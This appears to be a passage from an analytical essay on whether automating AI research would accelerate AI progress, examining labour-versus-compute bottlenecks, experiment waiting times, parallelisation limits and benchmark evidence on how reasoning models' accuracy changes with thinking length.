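| Total compute, in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

NormalCorp resembles a future leading AI company. AutomatedCorp represents the same company after AI has taken over its research, so its 50 years of work fit into one calendar year. The argument goes as follows:

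1. SlowCorp has 50 times less time than NormalCorp, a fifth of the staff and nobody above the median. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's total progress in at most a tenth of its year.
2. AutomatedCorp has 50 times more time than NormalCorp, 50 times the staff and much better researchers. The second step is thus at least as large as the first.
3. Unless something is special about the amount of labour that AI companies have now, AutomatedCorp should progress at least 10 times as fast as NormalCorp. Greenblatt and Lifland's best guess is 20 times.

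Anyone who rejects this conclusion must believe either that SlowCorp would do nearly as well as NormalCorp or that returns to labour drop at around today's level.

The staff grows by a much larger factor in the second step, to allow for the difficulty of dividing up work. Economists often describe this difficulty with an exponent λ, the parallelisation penalty, so that multiplying the number of researchers by n speeds up research by a factor of n^λ. If λ is 0.7 in the first step and 0.3 in the second, the extra staff contribute about equally, since 5^0.7 is 3.1 and 50^0.3 is 3.2. A commenter on the forum version of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* still thinks a factor of 10 is more likely than a factor of 20, partly because parallel groups may repeat each other's discoveries. A reply points out that even with λ at 0.4, having 50 times as many workers would increase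 speed fivefold, on top of the 50-fold increase that each AI researcher already has.

### Whether the inference works in both directions

The two steps can be equal even with diminishing returns. If progress grows as a fixed power of labour, every 50-fold increase in labour multiplies progress by the same factor, even when the power is below 1. Other curves with diminishing returns give very different results. In the next table, labour (L) is assumed to rise 50-fold at each step, from 1 for SlowCorp to 50 for NormalCorp and 2,500 for AutomatedCorp. Each curve fits the guess that NormalCorp achieves ten times as much as SlowCorp.

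| Progress as a function of labour L | NormalCorp compared with SlowCorp | AutomatedCorp compared with NormalCorp |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed power: L^0.59 | 10 times | 10 times |
| Logarithmic: ln(1 + L/3) | 10 times | 2.3 times |
| With a ceiling: L/(L + 11.25) | 10 times | 1.2 times |

The guess about SlowCorp is therefore not enough to estimate how much AutomatedCorp would gain. We would also need a reason to think that returns keep the same shape above today's level of labour.

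Greenblatt and Lifland offer such a reason by imagining aliens who are 50 times slower than humans, have researchers no better than the median human researcher, and have about as much computing power as humans. The aliens could run the same thought experiment, and their step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp would be like the human step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp. If they concluded that more speed would hardly help, anyone who thinks SlowCorp would struggle would have to say they were wrong. Since humans don't know how close they are to the limits of useful labour, they have no more reason than the aliens to expect returns to drop just above their own level.

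This is a good answer to someone who assumes that returns level off at human speed. But AutomatedCorp could use the same reasoning to expect another large gain from another 50-fold speedup, and so on forever. Greenblatt and Lifland accept that returns may give out in some extreme limit, for instance once researchers have done all the useful theory and worked out the best experiments to run. They see no particular reason to think this limit is close, but their argument can't rule that out.

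They also concede that the two steps differ. People lose time when they start a project or switch tasks, so going from a year to a week probably hurts more than going from a year to 50 years helps. SlowCorp also loses its best researchers, while AutomatedCorp mainly improves the typical ones. If a few excellent people matter most, improving the typical researchers helps less than losing the best ones hurts.

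### What fixed compute does to the comparison

Holding total compute constant isolates the effect of labour, but the ratio of compute to labour then differs greatly between the companies. SlowCorp has about 650,000 H100-years for each year of one researcher's work, NormalCorp has 2,500 and AutomatedCorp has one. SlowCorp is short of labour, while AutomatedCorp is more likely to be short of compute. Greenblatt and Lifland compare this with growing wheat on a fixed area of land, where a hundredth of the water would ruin the harvest but a hundred times more would hardly improve it. If labour and compute are similarly hard to substitute for each other, holding compute fixed makes the estimate for AutomatedCorp too high.

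Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that this matters much. They note that the compute used in AI research grew more than ten-million-fold in the 12 years before 2025, so research can't depend on a narrow range of ratios of compute to labour. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* also argues that labour can probably replace compute more easily in AI research than economists' estimates for other fields suggest.

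In the comments on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a critic says that the scarce input may be experiments close in size to the largest training runs. The number of these experiments didn't grow with total compute, because the largest runs grew too. According to a reply, AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller model and run many experiments near that size. This might mean using a thousand times less training compute, a loss equivalent to a little over four years of algorithmic progress by the reply's estimate. The critic agrees that this could work, but doubts that experiments on models the size of GPT-2, from 2019, could have led to tool use or reasoning models.

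Another commenter objects that SlowCorp would struggle partly because AI companies have adapted their methods to the present ratio of people to chips. An ordinary large training run takes longer than a week, so SlowCorp couldn't finish one. A company that had always worked under such conditions would have developed faster training runs and automated more of its experiments. The commenter thinks it would still be slower than NormalCorp but can't guess by how much. If it made a third of NormalCorp's progress instead of a tenth, the same symmetry would imply a threefold gain for AutomatedCorp.

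A third commenter suggests a simpler comparison than the three companies, in which AI gives a company more researchers who can think for longer between experiments. The gain then depends on how much an experiment improves when its designer has more time to think. The commenter tentatively expects those returns to be "quite harsh".

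## The view that experiments and coordination set the pace

Researchers learn an experiment's result only after it has run, however well they planned it. The writer Kevin Kelly used this point against forecasts of sudden AI-driven progress in *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay on his blog, The Technium. "Thinkism" is his name for the belief that enough intelligence can solve any problem by thought alone. He was replying to a scenario in which a new AI learns to design proteins within hours, orders them from online laboratories and has working nanotechnology a few days later.

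Kelly objects that nobody can discover how cells age just by reading and thinking about the existing literature, because it doesn't contain the necessary data. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a collider to learn anything new about subatomic particles. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and intelligence doesn't speed up a cell's metabolism. A simulated cell can run faster than a real one, but researchers have to test the simulation against real cells, and those tests can go no faster than the cells do.

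Kelly accepts that a very intelligent AI would speed up science and ask questions that no human would, but he rejects the idea that discoveries would follow within hours or days. His examples come from fields with slow physical processes. Mathematicians rarely wait for experiments, and in AI research the experiments are themselves computations, so their speed depends on the chips. How much waiting slows a project therefore depends on the share of the project's time it takes up.

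### What waiting does to a speedup

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer design, gives the overall gain when only part of a job gets faster. If a fraction f of the time goes to work that becomes S times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/S).

Suppose a ten-month project consists of eight months of thought and two months of experiments. If thought were instantaneous, the project would still take two months, a fivefold speedup. If thought were 50 times faster, the eight months would shrink to about five days, and the whole project would go 4.6 times as fast. *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (2025) applies Amdahl's law to science as a whole and gives an example in which AI does 40% of the work 90 times faster, but the total work gets done only about 65% faster.

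| Share of time spent waiting | Thought 10 times faster | 50 times faster | 1,000 times faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 14 | 20 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 34 | 91 | 100 |

If a fifth of research time is spent waiting, and faster thinking doesn't shorten the wait, a decade of projects done one after another still takes more than two years in a field that otherwise runs 50 times faster. This limits the argument that such a field reaches every milestone in a fiftieth of the time.

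A good thinker can reduce the amount of waiting, which the law treats as fixed. In the ten-month project, making thought infinitely fast instead of 50 times faster raises the overall speedup only from 4.6 times to 5. Keeping thought 50 times faster but cutting the experiments from two months to one raises it from 4.6 times to 8.6.

A mind running 50 times faster could also use the two months of experiments to do the thinking for about twelve other projects. Each project would still take at least two months, but total output would rise far more than fivefold, as long as there was enough equipment to run all the experiments at once. This doesn't work if each project depends on the results of the one before.

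### How much AI researchers expect to wait

Interviews in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) give a rough idea of how much waiting matters in AI research. In March 2024, the interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee, each thinking 30 times faster than a person. This would multiply the company's thinking labour by 900, while its compute for experiments and training kept growing at the usual rate.

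The researchers guessed that AI progress would be 2 to 20 times faster, and most named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. If the extra labour worked like a 900-fold increase in speed, the lowest guess would imply, by Amdahl's law, that about half of present research time is spent waiting, and the highest would imply about 5%. The sample was small and selective, with five people from the interviewers' own networks, and they answered before the first reasoning models came out.

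The researchers disagreed about how much more they could learn from the same experiments by thinking better. One expected a significant gain if researchers stopped making subtle mistakes, such as running an experiment and then realising that the question was misguided. Another suspected that a few experiments are far more valuable than the rest, so choosing better would help a lot. A more sceptical researcher replied that many people already choose experiments well and that noise in the results limits how much anyone can improve. Coding errors also waste little time in large experiments, because companies usually run a smaller version first.

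Some useful work needs little compute. One researcher mentioned better prompts, software that helps a model carry out tasks, and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model for a particular use). Another expected companies to assign some of their AI workers to paid jobs and buy more compute with the proceeds. That would ease the compute constraint, but only as fast as suppliers could provide the chips.

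### More researchers than research can use

Even with unlimited equipment, a company with 30 times as many researchers has to find useful work for all of them. In standard growth models, it always can. These models may include a parallelisation penalty, but each doubling of researchers still speeds up progress by the same factor, however many there are already. With λ at 0.4 in such a model, about 630 billion times as many researchers would make a year's progress in ten minutes.

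Trammell considers this implausible and gives the example of a robot factory. To double its productivity, engineers have to find improvements, put them in place and test them, probably over several rounds. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could do this in ten minutes. An accurate simulator of the production line would help by letting them test many changes at once.

The simulator is an example of what Trammell calls parallelisation technology, which covers anything that helps researchers divide up work, do it simultaneously and combine the results. In his model, effective research input is the smaller of two quantities:

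effective input = min(raw research input, parallelisation technology).

If a field has 1,000 researchers and good enough tools to make use of 5,000, hiring another 4,000 raises the effective input fivefold, but going from 5,000 researchers to a million adds nothing until the tools improve. Trammell thinks researchers have usually been the scarcer of the two, so the limit would hardly show up in historical data. The limit could start to matter if automation increased the number of researchers very quickly.

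Trammell distinguishes three cases in which reinvested improvements in AI would otherwise lead to an explosion in progress:

- If parallelisation technology improves at least as fast as effective research input, the explosion happens as in the standard model.
- If it improves more slowly than research input but faster than the technological frontier, the explosion still happens, but it takes longer.
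- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

Two features of AI research make a limit likely. Training runs have serial depth, meaning some computations have to wait for the results of earlier ones. More chips allow more runs at once, but only technological advances such as faster chips shorten each run. Researchers also have to learn from each other's results and avoid duplicating work.

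AI copies should be able to coordinate more easily than people. A new copy can start with the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the same context as an existing one, and copies can exchange code and experiment logs without years of education. One researcher Forethought interviewed thought that an AI workforce could avoid the conflicting interests and communication problems of human companies. Trammell expects a large one-time jump in the number of researchers who can usefully work together.

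Similarity also has a drawback, because identical copies have the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. Developers may eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones, though he thinks today's AI teams are much less varied. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) also doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel would bring dramatic gains.

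These coordination problems limit what a company gains from more researchers, but they are a reason to want faster ones, since one fast mind doesn't have to divide up its work. Only the need to run experiments one after another slows both fast thinkers and large teams.

Trammell suggests testing growing groups of AI agents on making the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficient. Researchers could see at what group size additional agents mostly duplicate work, and how much that size changes with better coordination tools. The agent teams that Wang and colleagues tested had only ten members, too few to reveal a limit in the thousands.

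### Whether thinking can replace compute

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs raises its ratio of compute to labour by σ%. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and a company can make up for a shortage of compute with enough labour. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input increasingly limits how much more of the other can add to output.

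The next table shows how much research effort grows when a company multiplies its thinking labour but keeps its compute fixed, assuming that the company initially spends equal amounts on both and that σ stays constant.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.893 | 2.9 | 7.3 | 16 | 325 |
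| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | No limit |
| 2.583 | 4.6 | 35 | 330 | No limit |

Amdahl's law is the case where σ is 0.5, so that row matches the one for 50% waiting. Research effort has a ceiling whenever σ is below 1, but the ceiling may be too high to matter for a long time. If σ is 0.893, a company could raise its research effort 16-fold with a thousand times the labour and still be far below the limit. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) describes three main influences on how far AI speeds up a field: the strength of such bottlenecks, the share of research tasks that AI performs, and its productivity at them.

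### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ for AI research from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They collected figures on staff numbers, wages, the rental price of chips and the compute used to train models. They measured how much companies increased research compute per employee as compute became cheaper relative to wages.

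In their baseline model, the inputs to research are labour and raw compute. In the alternative, compute matters only through the number of experiments it allows near the size of the largest models. The two models give opposite answers:

| Data used | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
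| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

σ cannot be negative in the model, but the main estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra thinkers add nothing unless the company can also run more large experiments.

The estimates differ because calculations became much cheaper relative to wages, while large experiments became more expensive. Companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute throughout the period. The baseline model uses the price of a calculation, so in that model companies were shifting their spending towards the input that was getting cheaper, as buyers do with substitutes. The alternative model uses the price of an experiment near the size of the largest models, which rose faster than wages as those models grew. In that model, companies were spending a growing share on the input that was getting more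 expensive, as buyers do when they can't replace it.

If σ is above 1, AI that can fully replace human researchers could set off an explosion in the quality of algorithms without any new chips, as long as progress outpaces the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If σ is below 1, an explosion would require ideas to become easier to find so quickly that human researchers alone could set it off, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

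They also point out that adding the size of the largest models shouldn't have changed the estimate of σ if the baseline model were right. This counts in favour of the alternative, but the data for it are worse. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. Under that assumption, a company can run the same number of near-frontier experiments every year, so the data contain no variation in the input that the alternative model is about. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio would do little harm if the true ratio were constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it was.

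The baseline result isn't entirely stable either. Whitfill and Wu describe all their checks as qualitatively similar, but calculating compute prices differently gives 0.89, slightly on the complements side of 1. Both models also treat all labour as the same. The companies in the data could hire more people, but not people who thought 50 times faster, so neither estimate directly measures how well longer or faster thought replaces compute.

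Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill, Wu and Trammell, call these estimates inconclusive, though they list compute bottlenecks among the best evidence against self-sustaining acceleration. They suggest that AI companies randomly vary how much labour and compute teams get, then compare the teams' progress. Using AI agents instead of people would make this cheaper. Companies could also ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both, which would be cheaper still.

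### Whether small experiments can stand in for large ones

In the alternative model, researchers can learn about large models from small ones. If they can reliably extrapolate from experiments a thousandth of the size, the same compute gives them a thousand times as many useful experiments. A fixed advantage of this kind doesn't change the conditions for an explosion in Whitfill and Wu's model, but they assume that AI would be no better at extrapolating than people. If better thinkers learned to extrapolate from smaller and smaller experiments, fixed compute would limit them much less.

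More efficient algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. When efficiency doubles, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. In the alternative model this gain cancels out, because the company uses the same improvement to make its largest models better and has to experiment on those. A company that stopped improving its largest models for a while could run the extra experiments.

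Small experiments are less useful if the best algorithms help only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms for pretraining, the main phase of training, improved 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the largest models. Over five years, those rates would compound to about 8-fold and 98-fold. They also describe an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. With T at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further has no effect unless T also rises.

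Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that such algorithms make an explosion on fixed compute less likely, but expects the effect to be small. He argues that AI companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, so their figures include little progress that came only from larger scale. This is a guess about the companies' internal practices, and he asks them to publish the data.

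Even if Davidson is right about the figures, researchers with small budgets still have to discover the algorithms. He gives a hypothetical example of a design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 calculations and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10^25. Someone working at the smaller scale would see a 10% gain and might drop the design, unless they could tell from a series of small runs that the gain grew with scale. Sometimes a small run may show no gain at all. For example, one researcher Forethought interviewed suggested that training on human feedback, which works with GPT-3 and GPT-4, may not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2.

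## How accuracy changes when a model thinks longer

Chess programs have long played better when they have more time to search. Language models gained a similar ability in late 2024, when OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) reports that on some mathematics and science benchmarks, reasoning matched the gain from up to ten times more training compute. Many models now have an effort setting, so researchers can give one model the same questions at several levels of effort and measure how its accuracy changes. These measurements are the most direct evidence on whether longer thought about a fixed problem keeps producing gains, though they cover minutes of thought, not weeks.

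### Accuracy at different effort settings

*GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026), one of the largest comparisons, tested 11 models at several thinking levels on 820 new problems. The problems require several kinds of reasoning but little specialist knowledge. In one, the model is asked which building hosted a meeting described in a letter from 1955. The letterhead includes a ZIP code, but ZIP codes didn't exist until 1963, so the right answer is that the meeting probably never happened.

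Patel and colleagues convert the scores into an ability scale measured in logits, the logarithm of the odds. On a typical problem where a model scores 50%, an ability gain of 0.6 would raise the score to about 65%, and a gain of 0.9 to about 71%. Going from low to high effort raised ability by 0.92 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.74 for GPT-5.4 Mini and 0.62 for GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.4 Pro's ability was only 0.012 higher at its top setting than at the one below, a difference well within the margin of error. There was still room for improvement, since even the best model got full marks in every run on only about 39% of the problems.

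Gains shrank faster on some kinds of problem than on others. On logical reasoning, moving from the low to the medium setting added 0.31 on average, and moving from medium to high added 0.26. On spatial and intuitive problems, the gain dropped from 0.42 to about 0.12. These figures don't give the gain per doubling of thinking, because the two steps may multiply the amount of thinking by different factors.

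*GPT-6 Astra*, by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, lists both scores and token counts for a model from autumn 2026. The firm's Intelligence Index combines tests of knowledge, reasoning, programming and office work.

| Effort setting | Low | Medium | High | Extra high | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens for the whole index, in millions | 10.3 | 18.2 | 25.6 | 32.3 | 54.3 |
| Minutes per task | 3.1 | 6.6 | 8.0 | 9.4 | 19.2 |
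| Index score | 43 | 52 | 55 | 55 | 57 |

From low to medium, the score rises by 9 points while the number of tokens not quite doubles, or about 11 points per doubling. From medium to max, the number of tokens triples but the score rises by only 5 points, or about 3 per doubling. If each doubling had kept adding about 11 points, the score would have risen by 17 points from medium to max. That gap is too large to be explained by rounding. A ceiling on the index can't explain it either, because GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points more than GPT-6 Astra in November, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

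So returns diminished faster than logarithmically, but the whole curve covers only about 2.4 doublings, and the longest setting averages 19 minutes per task. The effort setting also changes more than the amount of thought. Anthropic's documentation says that effort affects all output from its Claude models, including the final text and tool use. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* adds that the model learns in training how thorough to be at each level. A low setting therefore tests a model that has learned to be brief, which may make the first step up look unusually valuable. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Non-reasoning)* gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 45 with reasoning turned off, two points more than at low effort, but the model also produced more output with reasoning off, about 12 million tokens.

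### Losing a right answer by thinking further

Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, controlled the length of reasoning more tightly by setting exact token budgets for two open models, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B. Whenever a model was about to stop early, they added "Wait" to its chain of thought, and when it reached the budget, they cut it off and made it answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 60 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students.

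| Token budget | 500 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 28.2 | 37.8 | 46.5 | 53.8 | 55.8 | 54.9 |
| s1-32B | 24.8 | 33.2 | 41.8 | 47.1 | 47.6 | 45.8 |

For DeepSeek-R1-32B, each doubling of thinking tokens adds about 5 points of accuracy up to 2,000 tokens. The next three doublings add 9, 7 and 1 points, so the curve is S-shaped on a logarithmic scale. The curve clearly flattens, but the 0.9-point drop at the end is too small to establish a decline, since it is about half a problem out of 60.

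Zhou and colleagues also looked at 80 cases where this model had the right answer and then lost it. In 54 of them, the model explicitly reconsidered the answer and rejected it. For example, it correctly counted 220 arrangements within 4,000 tokens, but by 8,000 it had rechecked the boundary cases and changed the count to 198. In another 16, it tried a different method and made a mistake.

Models clearly overthink, but the length at which the harm outweighs the benefit is uncertain. Zhou and colleagues report that beyond about 7,000 tokens, answers change from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. Yet accuracy kept rising until 12,000 tokens, which is impossible if more answers changed for the worse than for the better.

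Adding "Wait" might itself make a model abandon a correct answer. To check this, Zhou and colleagues looked at 312 long answers that DeepSeek-R1-32B had produced without an added "Wait". Accuracy fell from 52.1% for answers of 8,000 to 10,000 tokens to 47.3% for those of 12,000 to 16,000. But models tend to write longer answers to harder problems, so accuracy would fall with length even if the extra thinking did no harm.

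Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, avoid this problem by comparing answers to the same question. They had each model answer every question five times and ranked the answers by length. One set of questions describes two objects, such as an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant probabilities, and asks how many there are. The answer is always two. As the models' reasoning got longer, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%, and DeepSeek R1's fell from 70% to 30% on questions with five distractions.

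Longer reasoning also hurt predictions of students' grades, as models shifted from sensible predictors to misleading ones, although a few worked examples mostly fixed this. On logic puzzles with many clues, every model became less accurate as it reasoned longer. OpenAI's o3 was less affected by distractions, and it did better at higher effort settings when the distraction was irrelevant computer code.

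Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to make longer reasoning fail, and they found no decline in accuracy with longer reasoning on standard arithmetic tests. Their results show that thinking longer can reduce accuracy, but not how often it does so in ordinary use. Distraction may also cause some of the extra length, since a distracted model has more to write about.

In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring how common the problem is. They cut each chain of thought after every step and made the model answer from what it had written so far. Across several models and benchmarks with images, stopping at the first correct answer would have raised accuracy by nearly ten points on average. On a visual mathematics test, for example, the model R1-VL solved 26.2% of the problems without written reasoning and 52.8% with its full reasoning. It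 would have solved 68.5% if it had stopped at its first correct answer.

Stopping at the perfect point requires already knowing the answer, and this method also counts a lucky guess mid-chain as a success. Luck is probably not the whole explanation, because models lost a correct answer on 24% of free-form questions but only 11% of multiple-choice questions, where lucky guesses are easier. Caldarella and colleagues also found that methods for ending the reasoning earlier cut a lot of redundant text but did not reduce the number of lost answers. To avoid losing answers, a model would need to detect when its answer is correct.

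### Why the gains fade

Much of the flattening on a benchmark comes from problems that the model has already solved. In *Token Budget Saturation*, Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026) tested a small, 7-billion-parameter model on school arithmetic and competition problems. With a budget of only 256 thinking tokens, it reached at least 95% of its accuracy without a limit. The budget covered only the thinking phase, so the model could still work through some steps in its answer. Zhou and colleagues found that the best budget rose from 1,000 tokens for the easiest problems in a mathematics test to 7,500 for the hardest.

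The model can't solve some other problems however long it thinks, because it lacks a fact or skill that it can't work out. Patel and colleagues found that going from medium to high effort helped about half as much with questions about world knowledge as with logic. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, Balachandran, Chen and colleagues tested nine models from early 2025 or before. They found that extra computation helped less as tasks became more complex, and that an unusually long answer was sometimes a sign that the model was struggling. Longer thinking thus raises the score mainly on problems of intermediate difficulty, and the gains shrink when few of those remain unsolved.

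Errors can also add up along the chain. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, treat a question as a choice among N possible answers. In their theory, the chance of error grows in proportion to N^(2/d), where d is the number of dimensions needed to describe the model's internal representation of the input. Reasoning splits this choice into n smaller ones with m options each, so that m^n = N. The total chance of error is at most the sum of the chances at each step, and this sum is proportional to

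n × m^(2/d).

Suppose d is 4 and there are a million possible answers. Choosing among all of them in one step gives a value of 1,000. Two steps with 1,000 options each reduce it to 63, and six steps with ten options each reduce it to 19, but twenty steps with two options each raise it to 28. The best number of options per step is e^(d/2), which is about 7 here, so the best number of steps is also about seven. The theory doesn't account for later steps that correct earlier ones, so a model that checks its work well could benefit from a longer chain.

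Sometimes a model gets stuck in a loop. Oladri and colleagues gave their small model 200 AIME problems and up to 10,000 tokens for each. It finished its reasoning on 113 of them, after about 4,100 tokens on average, and got 96.5% of those right. On the other 87, it was still reasoning when it reached the limit, and it got 11.5% right. The model was trained on a larger model's output, and models trained this way are known to repeat themselves endlessly more often than the larger models do. A loop produces nothing new however long it lasts, but some of the 87 runs may have just needed more tokens.

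Finally, a model can lose track of its earlier thoughts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a context window, the most text the model can take into account at once, of about a million tokens and a maximum output of 128,000 tokens per response. For anything longer, the model has to rely on notes or summaries. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows how much this can matter on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested the model in two ways. In one, the model kept only the notes it chose to write. In the other, it also kept its earlier reasoning, shortened when the record got long.

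| Score by effort setting, % | None | Low | Medium | High | Extra high | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps only its notes | 35.2 | 17.5 | 38.6 | 54.8 | 59.3 | 62.7 |
| Keeps its earlier reasoning | 96.7 | 98.0 | 98.4 | 99.9 | 98.4 | 98.6 |

When the model had only its notes, raising effort from low to max more than tripled its score. When its earlier reasoning was available, it solved nearly everything at every setting. The steep rise in the first row therefore probably reflects how well the model could reconstruct or write down what it would otherwise forget, more than how hard the games were. The scores in the second row are too close to 100% to show whether longer thinking would help with harder games. In both tests, max effort cost less than low effort.

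### What a logarithmic benchmark curve can hide

Benchmark scores often rise roughly with the logarithm of thinking time. A wide spread of problem difficulty can produce such a curve by itself, even when returns on each problem are constant, so we can't infer from the curve that returns on each problem are logarithmic. The same is true of whole fields of research.

Suppose that a model solves each problem at a constant rate. If a problem takes T minutes on average, the chance that the model has solved it after t minutes is

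1 − e^(−t/T).

Until the model solves the problem, each additional minute has the same chance of success, no matter how long the model has already worked. Suppose the average times in a benchmark range from one minute to a million minutes (almost two years) and are spread evenly across these six orders of magnitude. Then as many problems take 1 to 10 minutes on average as take 100,000 to a million. Averaging the formula over all the problems gives the share solved.

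| Minutes per problem | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share solved, % | 5.8 | 20.8 | 37.5 | 54.2 | 70.8 | 86.8 | 98.4 |

Over most of the range, each tenfold increase in time adds about 16.7 percentage points to accuracy, or one sixth of the problems. After t minutes, the model has solved most of the problems whose average solution time is well below t and few of those whose average is well above it, so multiplying t by ten adds about another sixth. For a single problem with an average solution time of 1,000 minutes, the chance of success instead grows almost in proportion to time for the first few hours. It is 1% after 10 minutes, 9.5% after 100 and 63% after 1,000.

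The opposite assumption produces a similar curve. Suppose that all problems are equally hard and that the chance of solving one in the next minute falls in inverse proportion to the time already spent. If the chance that a problem is still unsolved after t minutes is t^(−0.05), the model solves 11% of the problems in 10 minutes, 21% in 100 and 29% in 1,000. The benchmark curve is again close to logarithmic, but now the returns on each problem do diminish. A fast mind would gain far more from working on one problem for a long time if the constant-rate assumption is right than if this one is.

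Patel and colleagues provide some evidence for a wide spread of difficulty. They found that the average number of tokens models use rises roughly exponentially with a problem's difficulty. If the time a problem needs also rises exponentially, a benchmark with an even mix of difficulties would have times spread evenly over orders of magnitude. However, the number of tokens a model writes isn't the same as the number it needs, and models are also prone to loops and aimless checking on hard problems. Real benchmarks probably combine a wide range of difficulty with some decline on each problem.

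GPT-6 Astra's gains may likewise have shrunk because the model was producing fewer useful ideas on each task, or because few tasks in the index needed between 8 and 20 minutes of thinking. The index score alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### More training instead of longer thinking

Developers can often reach the same accuracy either by training a model more or by letting it think longer. Ruiloba Portilla grouped models by training compute and compared the best scores in each group at different token counts. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10^25 calculations needed 111,300 tokens, while those trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million, or 14 times as many. Ruiloba Portilla describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25 times, which doesn't match these token counts. Both ratios are consistent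 with an earlier estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs 10 to 100 times as much compute when it is used.

A developer trains a model once, but longer thinking adds computation to every answer. Suppose an answer takes the larger model 10^15 calculations and the smaller one 14 times as many. Training the smaller model saves 9 × 10^24 calculations, and the extra thinking uses up this saving after about 700 million answers. A product with a billion users could produce that many answers in a single day. For a research project that needs a few thousand very good answers, more thinking would take much less computation than more training.

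But longer thinking can substitute for training compute only within limits. In every half-year that Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores stopped rising beyond some number of tokens, so a weaker model can't match a stronger one's best score just by thinking longer. Villalobos and Atkinson found a similar limit in the other direction, where further training helps little unless the model also gets more compute for each answer. On most benchmarks, newer models could use more tokens before their scores levelled off. These results come mostly from comparing models that also differ in age and training methods, so they don't isolate the effect of training compute.

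A cleaner comparison uses two open models that OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger model had nine times as much training compute. On a benchmark of scientific programming, it gained about five times as much from each additional token as the smaller one. On tau2-bench, an easier test, the smaller model gained more. Ruiloba Portilla found that the larger model tended to gain more per token on harder benchmarks. If that holds generally, longer thinking is a poor substitute for more training when a model works on the hard problems that matter most in research.

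Newer models also often do better than older ones that think longer. Going from high to max effort gained GPT-6 Astra two points and doubled the tokens it used, while its successor gained five points at max effort within three months. Anthropic tells users that a new model at low or medium effort often beats an older one at high or maximum effort. Costs can also fall quickly. GPT-6.2 Sol, a smaller model from November, matched GPT-6 Astra's score at about 15% of the cost per task, mostly because each token cost a fifth as much.

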